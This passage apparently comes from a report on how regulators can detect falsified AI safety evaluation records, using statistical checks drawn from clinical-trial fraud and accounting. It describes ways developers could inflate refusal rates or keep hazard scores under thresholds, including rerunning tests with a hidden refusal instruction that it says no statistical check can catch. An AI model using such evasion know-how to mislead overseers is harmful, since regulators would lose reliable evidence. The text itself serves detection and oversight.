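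This method can detect a change of a single item. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes the software for it, gives an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. Accuracy is 0.8464, sensitivity is 0.81 and F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged items that are positive, is 0.4894. Of the 101,101 possible combinations of counts, only one fits these scores, with 81 correct positives and 850 correct negatives. If someone raised the accuracy to 0.8473, as if one more answer were correct, it would still pass GRIM, but with the same sensitivity, F1 would have to be 0.4909 rather than 0.4894.

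Averaged scores are harder to check for contradictions. Researchers often divide their data into several parts, score each part and average the scores. The average can differ from the score on the pooled data, and Fazekas and Kovács found no consensus on which is better. If a developer doesn't state which it used, the regulator should check the figures against both methods before calling them inconsistent.

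### Errors in published research

Fazekas and Kovács describe an analysis of 100 papers about software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Almost all the papers reported average scores on the same 20 test images. About 30% of each image lies outside the circular area that shows the eye, and software can easily tell that this border contains no vessels. Some researchers included the border in their scores and others did not, usually without saying which. A program that correctly labels 90% of the inner area and all of the border scores 93% if the border is included.

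About 30% of the scores fitted neither way of counting. Each of the others fitted only one, so researchers had been ranking methods by scores that were not comparable. A safety developer could similarly raise its score by padding a refusal test with requests that any model would refuse.

The checks also helped explain suspiciously good predictions of premature birth. The data contained 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. One paper reported a sensitivity of 91.39%, a specificity of 97.33% and an accuracy of 94.47%, but with those counts the accuracy should have been about 96.6%. The reported accuracy fits 244 positives much better, and the researchers had created artificial positive records to bring the total to 244.

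The paper averaged its scores over five parts of the data, so Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 possible ways to divide the original recordings. None could have produced the reported scores, but a division that included the artificial records could. The artificial records closely resemble the real ones, so a program trained on some records and tested on similar ones gets an inflated score. Another team had already reached this conclusion about 11 papers by rebuilding the papers' methods, which took far more work.

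Fazekas and Kovács got less clear results from highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions. They could test seven of the ten papers they selected. Two passed, three had a few inconsistent results that might be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. An unusual weighting explained the figures in one of those two, but Fazekas and Kovács found no explanation for the other.

Shepperd and colleagues checked 2,456 results from 49 papers that used machine learning to predict software defects. They found 262 inconsistent results across 16 papers. Many other results came with too little information to check. Their paper reports the number of uncheckable results as 823 in the text and 715 in a table, which shows how easily such discrepancies arise.

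These studies show that inconsistent figures are common in ordinary research, but none examined AI safety reports, so they do not show how often developers make such mistakes. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) recall in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* that an early tool of this kind found inconsistencies, and the researchers whose results it had checked confirmed that a typing error was the cause. A regulator that finds one impossible figure should therefore ask for a correction before it suspects misconduct.

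### Checking a safety report

A regulator can apply the same arithmetic to the tables in a submission. Suppose a developer reports these refusal rates:

| Category | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 200 | 96.0% |
| Poisons | 120 | 90.0% |
| Hacking | 180 | 95.0% |
| Total | 500 | 95.7% |

The three categories contain 192, 108 and 171 refusals, for a total of 471 out of 500, or 94.2%. Weighting the categories equally would give 93.7%. Neither figure matches the reported 95.7%, which no whole number of refusals out of 500 can produce.

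The developer may have left some prompts out of the total but not out of the categories. If so, it must have left out at least eight failures. Removing eight failures gives 471 out of 492, or 95.7%. The regulator should look for a count of 492 elsewhere in the submission and ask which prompts are missing. The missing prompts may have crashed or contained errors, but it would be surprising if only failures had such problems.

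The developer might also have weighted the categories by severity, but to reach 95.7% it would have to give poisons no more than about 6% of the weight. That would be hard to justify on grounds of severity.

Reviewers can also check a confidence interval against the reported sample size. For a pass rate p on n independent items, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. If a developer reports 90% ± 1.0 points on 400 prompts, the interval is too narrow. It should be ± 2.9 points, and ± 1.0 would require about 3,500 prompts. The developer may have run the 400 prompts eight or nine times and treated every answer as a separate prompt, which is a mistake because repeating a prompt provides little information about how the model would handle new ones.

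An interval of ± 1.5 points would probably have a different cause. That is one standard error, so the developer may have forgotten to multiply by 1.96. An interval wider than the formula gives may be correct, since a careful developer widens it when the test contains many rewordings of the same request. The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. If a model fails on none of 50 prompts, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model with a true failure rate of 5% would show no failures about 8% of the time.

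### When an explanation fits

The usual innocent explanations are rounding, weighting, excluded items and partial credit. The regulator can test each one against the numbers.

Excluding broken items from a single run cannot explain the score of 87.3% on 40 requests, because no test with fewer than 55 items can produce that score if each item is marked pass or fail. But if the developer ran the test five times and excluded three crashed attempts, 172 refusals out of 197 would give 87.3%. Partial credit could also explain the score if graders awarded tenths of a mark, since 34.9 out of 40 rounds up to 87.3%, but not if they awarded only half or quarter marks.

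However, a developer with enough freedom to choose weights and exclusions can explain almost any figure after the fact. An explanation is more convincing if it also accounts for the other numbers in the submission, or if the developer's instructions to its graders already described the scoring rule. A failed check proves that the figures or the description of the test is wrong, but not that anyone meant to mislead.

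### Distorted results that pass

These checks compare the developer's numbers with each other, not with what the model did. They are most likely to catch someone who edits one figure in a report and forgets to change the others. They will miss someone who edits the underlying records and lets software recalculate the scores, like the developer in the earlier example who marked 22 solved hacking tasks as failures.

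Selection is even harder to catch this way. A developer that removes solved tasks and openly reports the smaller total makes no arithmetic error, so readers cannot detect the missing tasks from its published figures.

Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about clinical trials in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. GRIM and SPRITE will not detect invented patient data if the data are plausible and the statistics are calculated correctly. Fabricators can also adapt as checks become routine. The software is publicly available, so a dishonest developer could run it before submitting.

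The checks are still worth running because they take little effort and need no access to the model. A regulator can strengthen them by requiring developers to report the number of items, runs, passes and exclusions behind every score, along with the scoring and averaging rules. Otherwise a developer can avoid the checks by publishing fewer details. But detecting invented records with correct totals requires different methods, such as the tests investigators use to find possible but very unlikely data in tables of patients' characteristics in clinical trials.

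## Statistical signs of invented or copied records

People who invent data usually get the averages right, because readers check them, but find it much harder to imitate the irregularities of real measurements. Fraud investigators use those irregularities to detect fabricated clinical trial data, and a regulator with item-level records can use many of the same checks.

### What real measurements look like

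A doctor who makes up patients in a trial of a blood-pressure drug may keep the invented readings close to normal, because an extreme reading might attract attention. The invented readings then vary less than real ones. Too much variation is also a warning sign, though it more often comes from a faulty instrument or a mix-up of units.

People who invent numbers also tend to favour certain final digits, a habit investigators call digit preference. Among 1,000 readings recorded to the nearest unit, each final digit should appear about 100 times, give or take 9 or 10. If 160 readings end in 7, someone probably made them up, but 160 ending in 0 may only mean that a nurse rounded the numbers on a dial.

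Fabricators also forget to check the calendar and record clinic visits on Sundays or public holidays. They often invent one column at a time, so the columns lack the relationships found in real data. Tall patients usually weigh more than short ones, for example, but height and weight may be uncorrelated in an invented table.

Copying data is easier than inventing it and often easier to detect. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) reproduces a table from a psychology paper that was later retracted for fabrication. The table has 32 cells and contains 15 duplicates.

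### Central statistical monitoring

Large clinical trials recruit patients at dozens of hospitals. In central statistical monitoring, the trial's coordinators run the same tests on every hospital's data and look for hospitals that differ from the rest. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk et al., 2025) describes a test that considers many measurements together. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a patient is from the average patient after allowing for correlations between the measurements. A record very far from the average may contain a data-entry error, and one suspiciously close to it may be invented.

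de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried this on a stroke trial from the early 1990s with 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom were real but never received the trial drugs. An analyst who did not know which centre was fraudulent ran 838 tests on each of them. The software flagged five centres and ranked the fraudulent one second. Its patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied far too little, and it had reported no minor side effects at all. Later protein tests explained the laboratory results, because every blood sample from the centre was a mixture taken from a few people.

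The top-ranked centre looked unusual because its patients were older and sicker than those at other centres, so a regulator that punished the most unusual centre would have chosen the wrong one. The software could have flagged the fraudulent centre after receiving a quarter of its data, about a year before the trial's own staff ordered a detailed analysis. But this is a single case with cleaned-up data, and several of the researchers work for the company that sells the software.

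Planting fake records in real data gives a better idea of what monitoring misses. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, added invented patients to a trial's data, and their programs found those whose values were too close to the average. The programs missed several others, either because the data didn't meet the programs' assumptions or because a centre had too few fake patients.

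In *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, Tiikkainen, Collin and Koneswarakantha (2026) tested ways to detect altered data, using data from 15 completed trials. They shuffled the patients among the sites to remove existing differences between sites, altered the data at three random sites, and repeated this 100 times. Their best method found most sites with shifted averages or exaggerated variation and raised very few false alarms. It found fewer than half of the sites where they had made each value depend on the one before or given patients' measurements an unusual pattern over time. A simpler method based on site averages caught more of the altered sites but flagged many more unaltered ones.

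Only six of the 30 reports covered by the review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* tested monitoring methods by planting problems in real trial data. Comparisons with inspections also show how often monitoring flags sound sites. Marler and co-workers (2013) looked at six sites where inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found no deviations. Central monitoring had flagged five of them, four at the lowest level of concern.

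### Carlisle's method for baseline tables

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a method that needs only the baseline table found at the start of most trial reports. This table compares the groups' age, weight and so on before treatment. If the researchers assigned patients to groups at random, any differences are due to chance, and their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

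A fabricator who wants the groups to look well matched often makes them too similar, which produces too many p-values near 1. Nick Brown gives an example in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (2017). If two groups of 100 people have average ages of 43.31 and 42.74, with standard deviations of about 8.6, the p-value is 0.64. That one result wouldn't look odd, but someone who invents ten such rows also invents ten p-values, usually without realising it.

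Carlisle's method combines the p-values with Stouffer's formula. The investigator converts each one to a z-score (the number of standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve), adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of how many there are. In Brown's example, five variables have p-values of 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. Their z-scores add up to 4.54, and dividing by √5 gives 2.03. Groups as similar as this would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

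In 2012 Carlisle used baseline tables to show that one researcher's trials were very unlikely to be random, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions. His *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) surveyed 5,087 trials from eight journals. The combined p-value was within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in 15.2% of the trials that had not been retracted and 43% of the 72 that had, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

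A stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000 flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials, when chance would produce about one at most. Chance clearly does not explain the excess. The survey lists possible causes that include fraud, honest error, correlated variables and poor methods, but it could not establish which were responsible. The same threshold flagged only 8 of the 72 retracted trials, 7 of them by one group of researchers.

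Brown examined three trials that the survey had ranked as suspicious in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and found an ordinary explanation for each:

- A hepatitis trial had three baseline variables, one of which was the sum of the other two. Removing it raised the combined p-value from 0.00002 to 0.001.
- An epilepsy trial reported an average IQ of 92 for one group. If this was a typing error for 103, the oddity disappears.
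- A psoriasis trial had apparently labelled standard deviations as standard errors. Taken literally, its figures gave the patients' ages a standard deviation of about 80 years. Correcting the label changed the p-value from 0.006 to 0.79.

Three trials are too few to show how often this happens, as Brown says. He also suggests that groups that are too similar are better evidence of fabrication than groups that are too different, because a fabricator has no reason to draw attention to a failed randomisation.

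### The problem of unknown correlations

The hepatitis trial illustrates a more general objection to Stouffer's formula, which is that it treats every row as separate evidence. If two groups happen to have similar weights, they will probably have similar waist measurements and blood pressures too, so several close matches may be little more surprising than one.

Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, worked out how much correlation between the variables matters. They square the z-score for each variable and add up the squares. A very small total means the groups are too similar. For k variables the total averages k, whatever the correlations, but its variance is 2k if the variables are independent and 2k² if they are perfectly correlated, so a small total is much less surprising in the second case. The table gives the chance of suspecting an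 honest trial when the investigator assumes independence and intends a 5% false-alarm rate.

| True correlation between every pair | 10 variables | 25 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 11% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 50% | 60% |

Assuming that the variables are perfectly correlated makes the test too lenient. If the true correlation is 0.75, the test will flag an honest trial with 25 variables less than once in 10¹⁹ tries, but it will also hardly ever flag a dishonest one. Proschan and Shaw therefore recommend assuming a high but imperfect correlation and treating a flagged result as a reason to investigate.

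They apply this to a retracted study of 24 dogs whose groups matched closely on eight measurements. If the measurements are independent, the p-value for two of the groups is about 0.00001. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.14. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, higher than anyone would expect in a real experiment, it is 0.0055. The dog study therefore looks suspicious under any realistic assumption about correlation, but many trials would not.

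Rounding can also make honest data look suspicious. In *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023) consider a trial with 200 patients per group and a standard deviation in age of 10 years. They say that if the journal reports mean ages in whole years, the p-value will exceed 0.99 about 70% of the time. The correct figure is nearer 37%, which is still far above the 1% expected without rounding. In *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, Barnett (2023) simulated honest trials and found that a test of whether p-values are evenly spread raised many false alarms when data were skewed, rounded or based on small yes-or-no counts. His own method did better, but some of the tables it flagged in a set of 2,245 published trials had only reporting errors or an unusual layout. He recommends it for targeted checks rather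 than for screening every trial.

Surveys using these methods have reached very different results. Levayer and colleagues checked categorical data such as sex, rather than averages, in 167 trials from spine journals and found roughly what chance predicts. Five trials had groups that were too similar at the 0.99 level, when two were expected. Three of the five had possible explanations, though one of those three came from a research group already under suspicion. They concluded that readers can generally assume the trials are genuine. A reply, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, objects that published data can't show whether fraud occurred, because only an investigation can establish why a table looks odd.

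Klang and Olsson (2026) found far more anomalies in the latest survey, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, which covered 568 trials from all fields of medicine. By chance, 5% of the trials would be classed as too similar and 5% as too different, but the actual figures were 7.9% and 18.3%. Klang and Olsson then recalculated the results under different assumptions about correlation.

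| Assumed correlation | Too similar | Too different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

They conclude that the method withstands most criticism, and point out that a correlation of 0.8 between all variables is unlikely. But the excess of trials that are too similar, which is the better sign of fabrication, disappears at a correlation of 0.4. The method also flagged trials with more than seven variables nearly twice as often as the others, as expected from Proschan and Shaw's calculation. The survey is good evidence that baseline tables contain many errors, but it gives little indication of how many trials someone invented.

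A regulator with the underlying records can avoid most of this dispute by running a permutation test that shuffles patients between the groups but keeps each patient's measurements together. This preserves the correlations, so nobody has to guess them.

### What the raw data revealed

Carlisle's later paper, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), shows how much more raw data can reveal. As an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, he checked 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. He had a spreadsheet with every patient's measurements for 153 of them.

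| | Trials | With false data | Fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet supplied | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The 44% is not the rate of fraud in medical trials. Carlisle first requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious, and from 2019 the journal routinely requested them only from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts. His definition of false data also includes impossible values and wrong calculations, which can be honest mistakes. The 26% are trials that, in his judgement, the researchers had ruined through lying or incompetence. Mo and colleagues go further than he did by describing those trials as containing fabricated data.

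The gap between 44% and 2% therefore exaggerates the benefit of raw data, but the benefit is real. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had baseline tables that looked unremarkable, with a combined p-value above 0.01. Requesting spreadsheets only when the summary looked odd would have missed most of the 73.

Carlisle's methods were fairly simple. He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that repeats stood out, plotted columns in their original order to find recurring sequences, and examined the digits after the decimal point separately. One spreadsheet, with 536 rows and 91 columns, took him more than 24 hours, and its copied segments became visible only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight. In another case, he noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision, and the researchers then explained that a medical student had made up the data.

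Reviewers can sometimes detect copying from summaries alone. One trial reported 32 counts of patients, such as 26 or 66 out of 100, and every count was even. Entering every patient twice would produce this pattern. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, all 32 would be even in about one in four billion trials.

### Copied blood profiles and device tests

Drug regulators have found less obvious copying in bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. A laboratory gives both drugs to a few dozen volunteers, takes blood many times after each dose and plots the drug's concentration over time. People absorb and clear drugs at different speeds, so two volunteers should not have almost identical curves.

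In 2016 the FDA announced that inspectors had found that volunteers' samples had been substituted and manipulated at Semler, an Indian contract laboratory. In 2021 it rejected studies by Synchron, another Indian contractor, after finding data it judged to be false, including concentration curves too alike to have come from different people. In both cases drug companies had to repeat their studies elsewhere.

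If a laboratory analyses one person's blood under two names, the two sets of readings will differ slightly because no instrument is perfectly precise. Investigators therefore have to look for near-copies, which a search for exact duplicates would miss. But 40 volunteers make 780 possible pairs, and a few will look similar by chance, so investigators need to know how close the closest pair usually is in studies with genuine data.

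In February 2024 the FDA warned medical device manufacturers that it was receiving more unreliable data from outside testing laboratories, some of it invented and some copied from other companies' submissions. A copied report may look normal on its own. Carlisle found that the spreadsheets from three trials by the same researchers shared some patients, with altered ages, heights or weights. He noticed this only when he reviewed the three together.

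### Applying the checks to AI test records

Central monitoring does not work well for a clinical trial run at one centre, and a single AI evaluation submission resembles such a trial because it has no separate hospitals to compare. A regulator can still compare parts of the submission, such as results from different test dates, graders or categories of prompt. The regulator also has better records than a clinical investigator would, because computers log details that people rarely think to fake.

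Duplicate outputs are the simplest sign to check. Short duplicates are weak evidence, since a model may refuse hundreds of requests with the same sentence, but long ones are suspicious if the developer used a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even if the model had a 95% chance of repeating each token, it would repeat a 300-token answer exactly only about once in five million tries (0.95³⁰⁰). There can still be an innocent cause, because some software saves and reuses answers to reduce costs. The developer should be able to show that it had this feature switched on.

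In an earlier example, a developer tested 500 requests, duplicated the records and reported 1,000. If it copied the outputs unchanged, a search for duplicates would find them. If it reworded the copies, the number of refusals in every category would still be even, as in the trial with 32 even counts.

Token counts and timestamps can expose a replaced output. Suppose a model wrote a harmful 600-token reply in 12 seconds, and the developer later swapped it for a 20-token refusal. If the developer forgot to change the token count and timestamps, the record shows a one-line refusal with a count of 600 tokens and a generation time of 12 seconds. The regulator can recount the tokens in every output automatically. It should first check whether the model reasons before it answers, since hidden reasoning uses tokens and time that the final text doesn't show.

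Even if someone has updated the fields, the relationships between them may be wrong. Longer outputs take longer to generate, so durations should rise with token counts. The total run time should also be consistent with the individual task times. If 400 tasks take an average of 90 seconds each and the developer ran eight at a time, the whole test needs about 75 minutes. A log that shows every task finishing within 20 minutes needs an explanation, though the developer may only have misreported how many tasks it ran at once.

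Invented scores also tend not to track prompt difficulty. In the earlier example with 20 comparison models, the developer's model had 50 failures on the reference sample, 20 of them on the 50 hardest prompts. If a developer invented 30 failures and scattered them at random over 500 prompts, only about three would land among the 50 hardest. A real model with 30 failures would probably have many more there.

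### Why honest runs can look too regular

Clinical investigators treat low variation as a sign of fabrication, but this sign can mislead when the same AI test is run repeatedly. Suppose a developer runs the same 500 harmful prompts five times, and the model refuses 448, 449, 450, 451 and 452 of them. Under the binomial formula, the standard deviation of the number of refusals is √(500 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 6.7. By that formula, five results this close together would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

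The formula is the wrong one here. It describes what happens when the developer draws new prompts for each run, so that some runs get harder prompts than others. Repeating the same prompts removes that source of luck. If prompt i has a probability pᵢ of a refusal, and the prompts are independent, the variance of the score is

[p̄(1 − p̄) − v] / n

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, v is their variance across prompts and n is the number of prompts. The binomial formula leaves out v, so it gives too large an answer unless every prompt has the same chance of a refusal.

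Suppose the model always refuses 430 of the prompts, never refuses 30 and refuses the other 40 half the time. It still refuses 90% of the prompts on average, but only the results on those 40 can change from run to run. The standard deviation falls from 6.7 refusals to √(40 × 0.25), or 3.2, and five results as close as the developer's occur about 9% of the time. If the developer had used settings that make the model nearly deterministic, five identical scores would be unremarkable.

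The size of the effect depends on how many items are uncertain. For the coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times on 500 tasks, the binomial formula predicts a typical gap of 5.9 points between the best and worst runs. The actual gap was only slightly smaller, at 5.0 points.

With item-level records, a regulator can estimate how much the total should vary between runs. Suppose the records of five runs show that the model refused 100 prompts about half the time and 400 every time. The total refusals per run should have a standard deviation of 5. If the totals are 450, 450, 451, 450 and 449, the chance of such close agreement is less than one in a thousand. Someone who chose a target of about 450 and scattered the failures at random would produce this pattern. Totals that vary more than the binomial formula allows also need an explanation, but the cause is usually something that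 affected many prompts at once, such as a crashed tool or a change of model version.

### Records that AI helps to fake

All of these checks depend on fabricators making mistakes. Mo and colleagues warn that generative AI can already produce convincing fake clinical papers, which raises the prospect of invented trials with none of the traditional warning signs. Faking records is easier for a dishonest AI developer, who can have a real model produce them, than for a dishonest doctor, who has to imagine how real patients would vary.

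Suppose a developer's model answers 10% of harmful requests. The developer adds a hidden instruction to refuse anything doubtful, reruns all 500 test prompts, and submits the new records with the instruction removed. Every output comes from a real model, so the token counts match the durations, failures occur mostly on the hard prompts, and repeated runs vary as they should. Only the description of the model's setup is false. No test of digits, duplicates or variation can detect that, and the rerun would cost the developer very little.

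The checks remain useful against developers who alter a few records by hand, copy files to enlarge a sample or forget to update a log. These cases may well be more common than careful forgery, since a person under pressure to fix one bad number does not always plan carefully. But as faking gets easier, a clean result becomes weaker evidence that records are genuine, because a competent forger's records would also contain no anomalies.

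## Patterns across many submissions, as used against accounting fraud

Comparing many submissions may reveal problems that a regulator would miss when reviewing each one alone. Financial regulators often work this way because dishonest accounts can look plausible individually. Across thousands of companies, small distortions in the same direction can form a pattern that honest accounts would not produce.

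### First digits

In many collections of financial figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This comes to 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 12.5% for 3, falling to 4.6% for 9.

Sums of money often follow Benford's law because they tend to grow by percentages and to range from very small to very large. An account that grows by 7% a year takes about ten years to get from $1,000 to $2,000, but only about a year and a half to get from $9,000 to $10,000. Its balance therefore has a first digit of 1 for 30.1% of the time it takes to grow from $1,000 to $10,000. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly. *Accruals, Earnings Quality and Research Methodology*, by Lee, Dobiyanski and colleagues, includes digit counts among the methods for finding anomalies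 in accounts. An anomaly can have an innocent cause, though. A shop that mostly sells $45 shoes will have far more receipts beginning with 4 than the law predicts.

Percentages from a fixed test usually don't follow Benford's law, because they cannot exceed 100 and tend to cluster. If most models refuse between 80% and 99% of a set of harmful requests, most honestly reported refusal rates will begin with 8 or 9.

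Quantities such as the tokens, time or computing cost of each task in an evaluation log are better candidates, but only if they span a wide range. Suppose token counts form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of 3 of the median, their first digits will match Benford's law to within a percentage point. But if two-thirds lie within a factor of 1.5, the share beginning with 1 could be anything from 5% to 61%, depending on the median. A limit on output length also spoils the match, because many outputs will stop at the same count.

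Where Benford's law applies, about 150 of 500 genuine task durations should begin with 1, give or take 10. If someone made up all 500 and spread the first digits evenly, only about 56 would. But if someone made up 20 of them this way, the expected count would fall by only about four. Copying all the records doesn't change the share of each first digit, and rerunning the test with a hidden instruction to refuse produces genuine durations, so the check would miss both. It is therefore useful mainly for detecting durations that someone made up by hand in large numbers.

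### Too few small losses

Reported numbers can also cluster just inside a limit. If staff need approval for expenses of $5,000 or more, a large number of claims for $4,900 suggests that people are adjusting their claims to avoid needing approval. Economists call this bunching, and the best-known example in accounting occurs at the line between profit and loss.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. Unusually few also reported earnings just below the previous year's. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss managed their earnings to show a profit, and that 8% to 12% of those facing a small decline in earnings did so to show an increase.

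The test sorts companies into narrow bands by profit, usually measured relative to company size, and compares each band with its two neighbours. Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024), in *Kinked accounting?*, set out the formula. If the band holds a share p of the N companies, and its neighbours hold q and r, then

z = [p − ½(q + r)] / s

s = √{[p(1 − p) + ¼(q + r)(1 − q − r)] / N}

Suppose 2% of 10,000 companies report a small loss, 3% a slightly larger loss and 5% a small profit. A smooth distribution would put about 4% in the small-loss band. The shortfall has a z-score of about −10, far beyond what chance would explain. With only 100 companies, the same shares give a z-score of about −1, which chance could easily produce. Chardonnens and Wallmeier criticise this dependence on sample size. They also warn that the neighbouring bands may be distorted. In this example, the 5% probably includes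 companies that moved up from the small-loss band, which makes the gap look deeper than it is.

In *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2021) explain why the gap should lie so close to zero. In their model, a chief executive receives a fixed bonus B for not reporting a loss, and adjusting the result by an amount a costs γa²/2. Because the cost rises with the square of the adjustment, only companies near zero adjust their results to reach it. This leaves an empty range of reported results just below zero, with a width of √(2B/γ), so a bonus four times as large doubles the width. Using American data from 1992 onwards, Gibbs and colleagues estimate that companies had moved about 15% of annual results from loss to profit.

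None of this has to be fraud, because a company can also cross the threshold with a permitted accounting choice or by delaying some spending until January.

### The dispute over the cause

Durtschi and Easton (2005) argued in *Earnings Management?* that researchers' own methods could produce the gap. To compare large and small companies, researchers often divided profit by market value. Investors value loss-making companies less, so this division moves small losses further from zero. Researchers also left out companies with no recorded share price, many of which had small losses.

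In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (2015), Burgstahler and Chuk replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that a change of method can hide the gap, not that the original method created it. Durtschi and Easton had used bands of the same width for all companies, so very small companies dominated the results near zero. When Burgstahler and Chuk matched the width to company size, the gap reappeared in the three larger quarters of companies by size, even without dividing earnings by market value. They found the share-price effect only in the quarter of companies with the lowest share prices, which accounted for about 10% of the gap.

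Other replies compared similar figures for which managers had different incentives. According to Burgstahler and Chuk, several studies found gaps in measures that managers had reason to adjust, but no gaps in closely related measures with the same scaling and selection. One of these studies, *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling*, used a matched-pair design on reported earnings per share to avoid the selection problem.

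Changes over time give less clear support. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that the American gap vanished soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting. If research methods had caused the gap, a change in the law shouldn't have removed it. But *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) questioned whether the law was responsible, since the gap may have been shrinking already as newly listed internet companies changed the sample. In Europe, Chardonnens and Wallmeier found that the gap survived similar but weaker reforms.

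A more troublesome objection is that the gap is real but may not be caused by accounting tricks. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) studied accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash and so depends on estimates. If companies were using accruals to turn small losses into small profits, those with small profits should have had more aggressive accruals than those with small losses, but the two groups looked alike. They acknowledge that their measure may be too weak to detect the manipulation, but also suggest that staff may work harder when a profit is within reach, or that stock exchanges prefer to list profitable companies.

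Gibbs and colleagues tried to separate effort from accounting by using cash flow, which is harder to manipulate. Only about 4% of cash flow results had moved above zero, compared with 15% for profit. This suggests that accounting choices explain much of the gap, though companies also have less reason to aim for zero cash flow. The original finding holds up fairly well against the criticism about scaling. It is still unclear how much of the gap reflects misreporting, and Burgstahler and Chuk note that the gap doesn't show which companies moved their results.

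### Hazard scores just under a threshold

AI developers face similar thresholds. A developer's safety framework may require stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain hazard score. The EU Code creates another threshold through its comparison to a reference model, which can help a developer avoid external evaluation. If many submitted scores fell just below such thresholds and few fell just above, a regulator would have reason to ask why.

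Suppose the threshold is 20% on a hacking test. A developer whose model scores 21% could get below it with a change that would look small, such as dropping a few solved tasks or counting some half-finished break-ins as failures. A developer whose model scores 45% would have to alter the results far more, and is therefore more likely to accept the score.

The innocent explanations from accounting also apply here. A developer might retrain a model that scored 21% until it really scored 19%, as the threshold is meant to encourage. It might also cancel every model that stayed above the threshold and never submit evidence for those models. Either practice would leave a gap above the threshold without any false records.

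A regulator could make the same comparisons as the accountants. If scores bunch below 20% on the hacking test but not on a similar test without a threshold, misreporting or training aimed narrowly at the test becomes more likely, because retraining that reduced a model's hacking ability should lower both scores. The regulator should also record every change to a threshold, since a developer that sets its own could raise it to 25% instead of lowering the model's score.

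### Ranking filings for inspection

Investigators also need to decide whose accounts to inspect first. Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, profiled companies that had manipulated their earnings and built the M-score from eight figures in their accounts. CFA Institute (2013) divides the eight into signs of manipulation and motives for it. The signs are unpaid customer bills growing faster than sales (DSRI), more spending recorded as assets (AQI), slower depreciation (DEPI) and profits with little cash behind them (TATA). The motives are shrinking profit margins (GMI), fast sales growth (SGI), rising overheads (SGAI) and rising debt (LVGI). LSEG's *Analysing SP500 companies stocks with Beneish m-score and Altman z-score* sets out the score:

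M = −4.84 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

TATA is accruals as a share of total assets. The other seven variables compare this year with last year and equal 1 if nothing has changed. A company with no changes and no accruals scores −2.48. If customers' unpaid bills rise by half relative to sales and accruals reach 6% of assets, the score becomes −1.74.

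That is just over a common cut-off of −1.78. Wikipedia's *Beneish M-score* calls a company above this cut-off "likely to be a manipulator", which is misleading because the model uses the normal curve to turn the score into a probability, and −1.78 corresponds to less than 4%. A company at the cut-off is much more likely to be a manipulator than an average one, but it is still probably honest.

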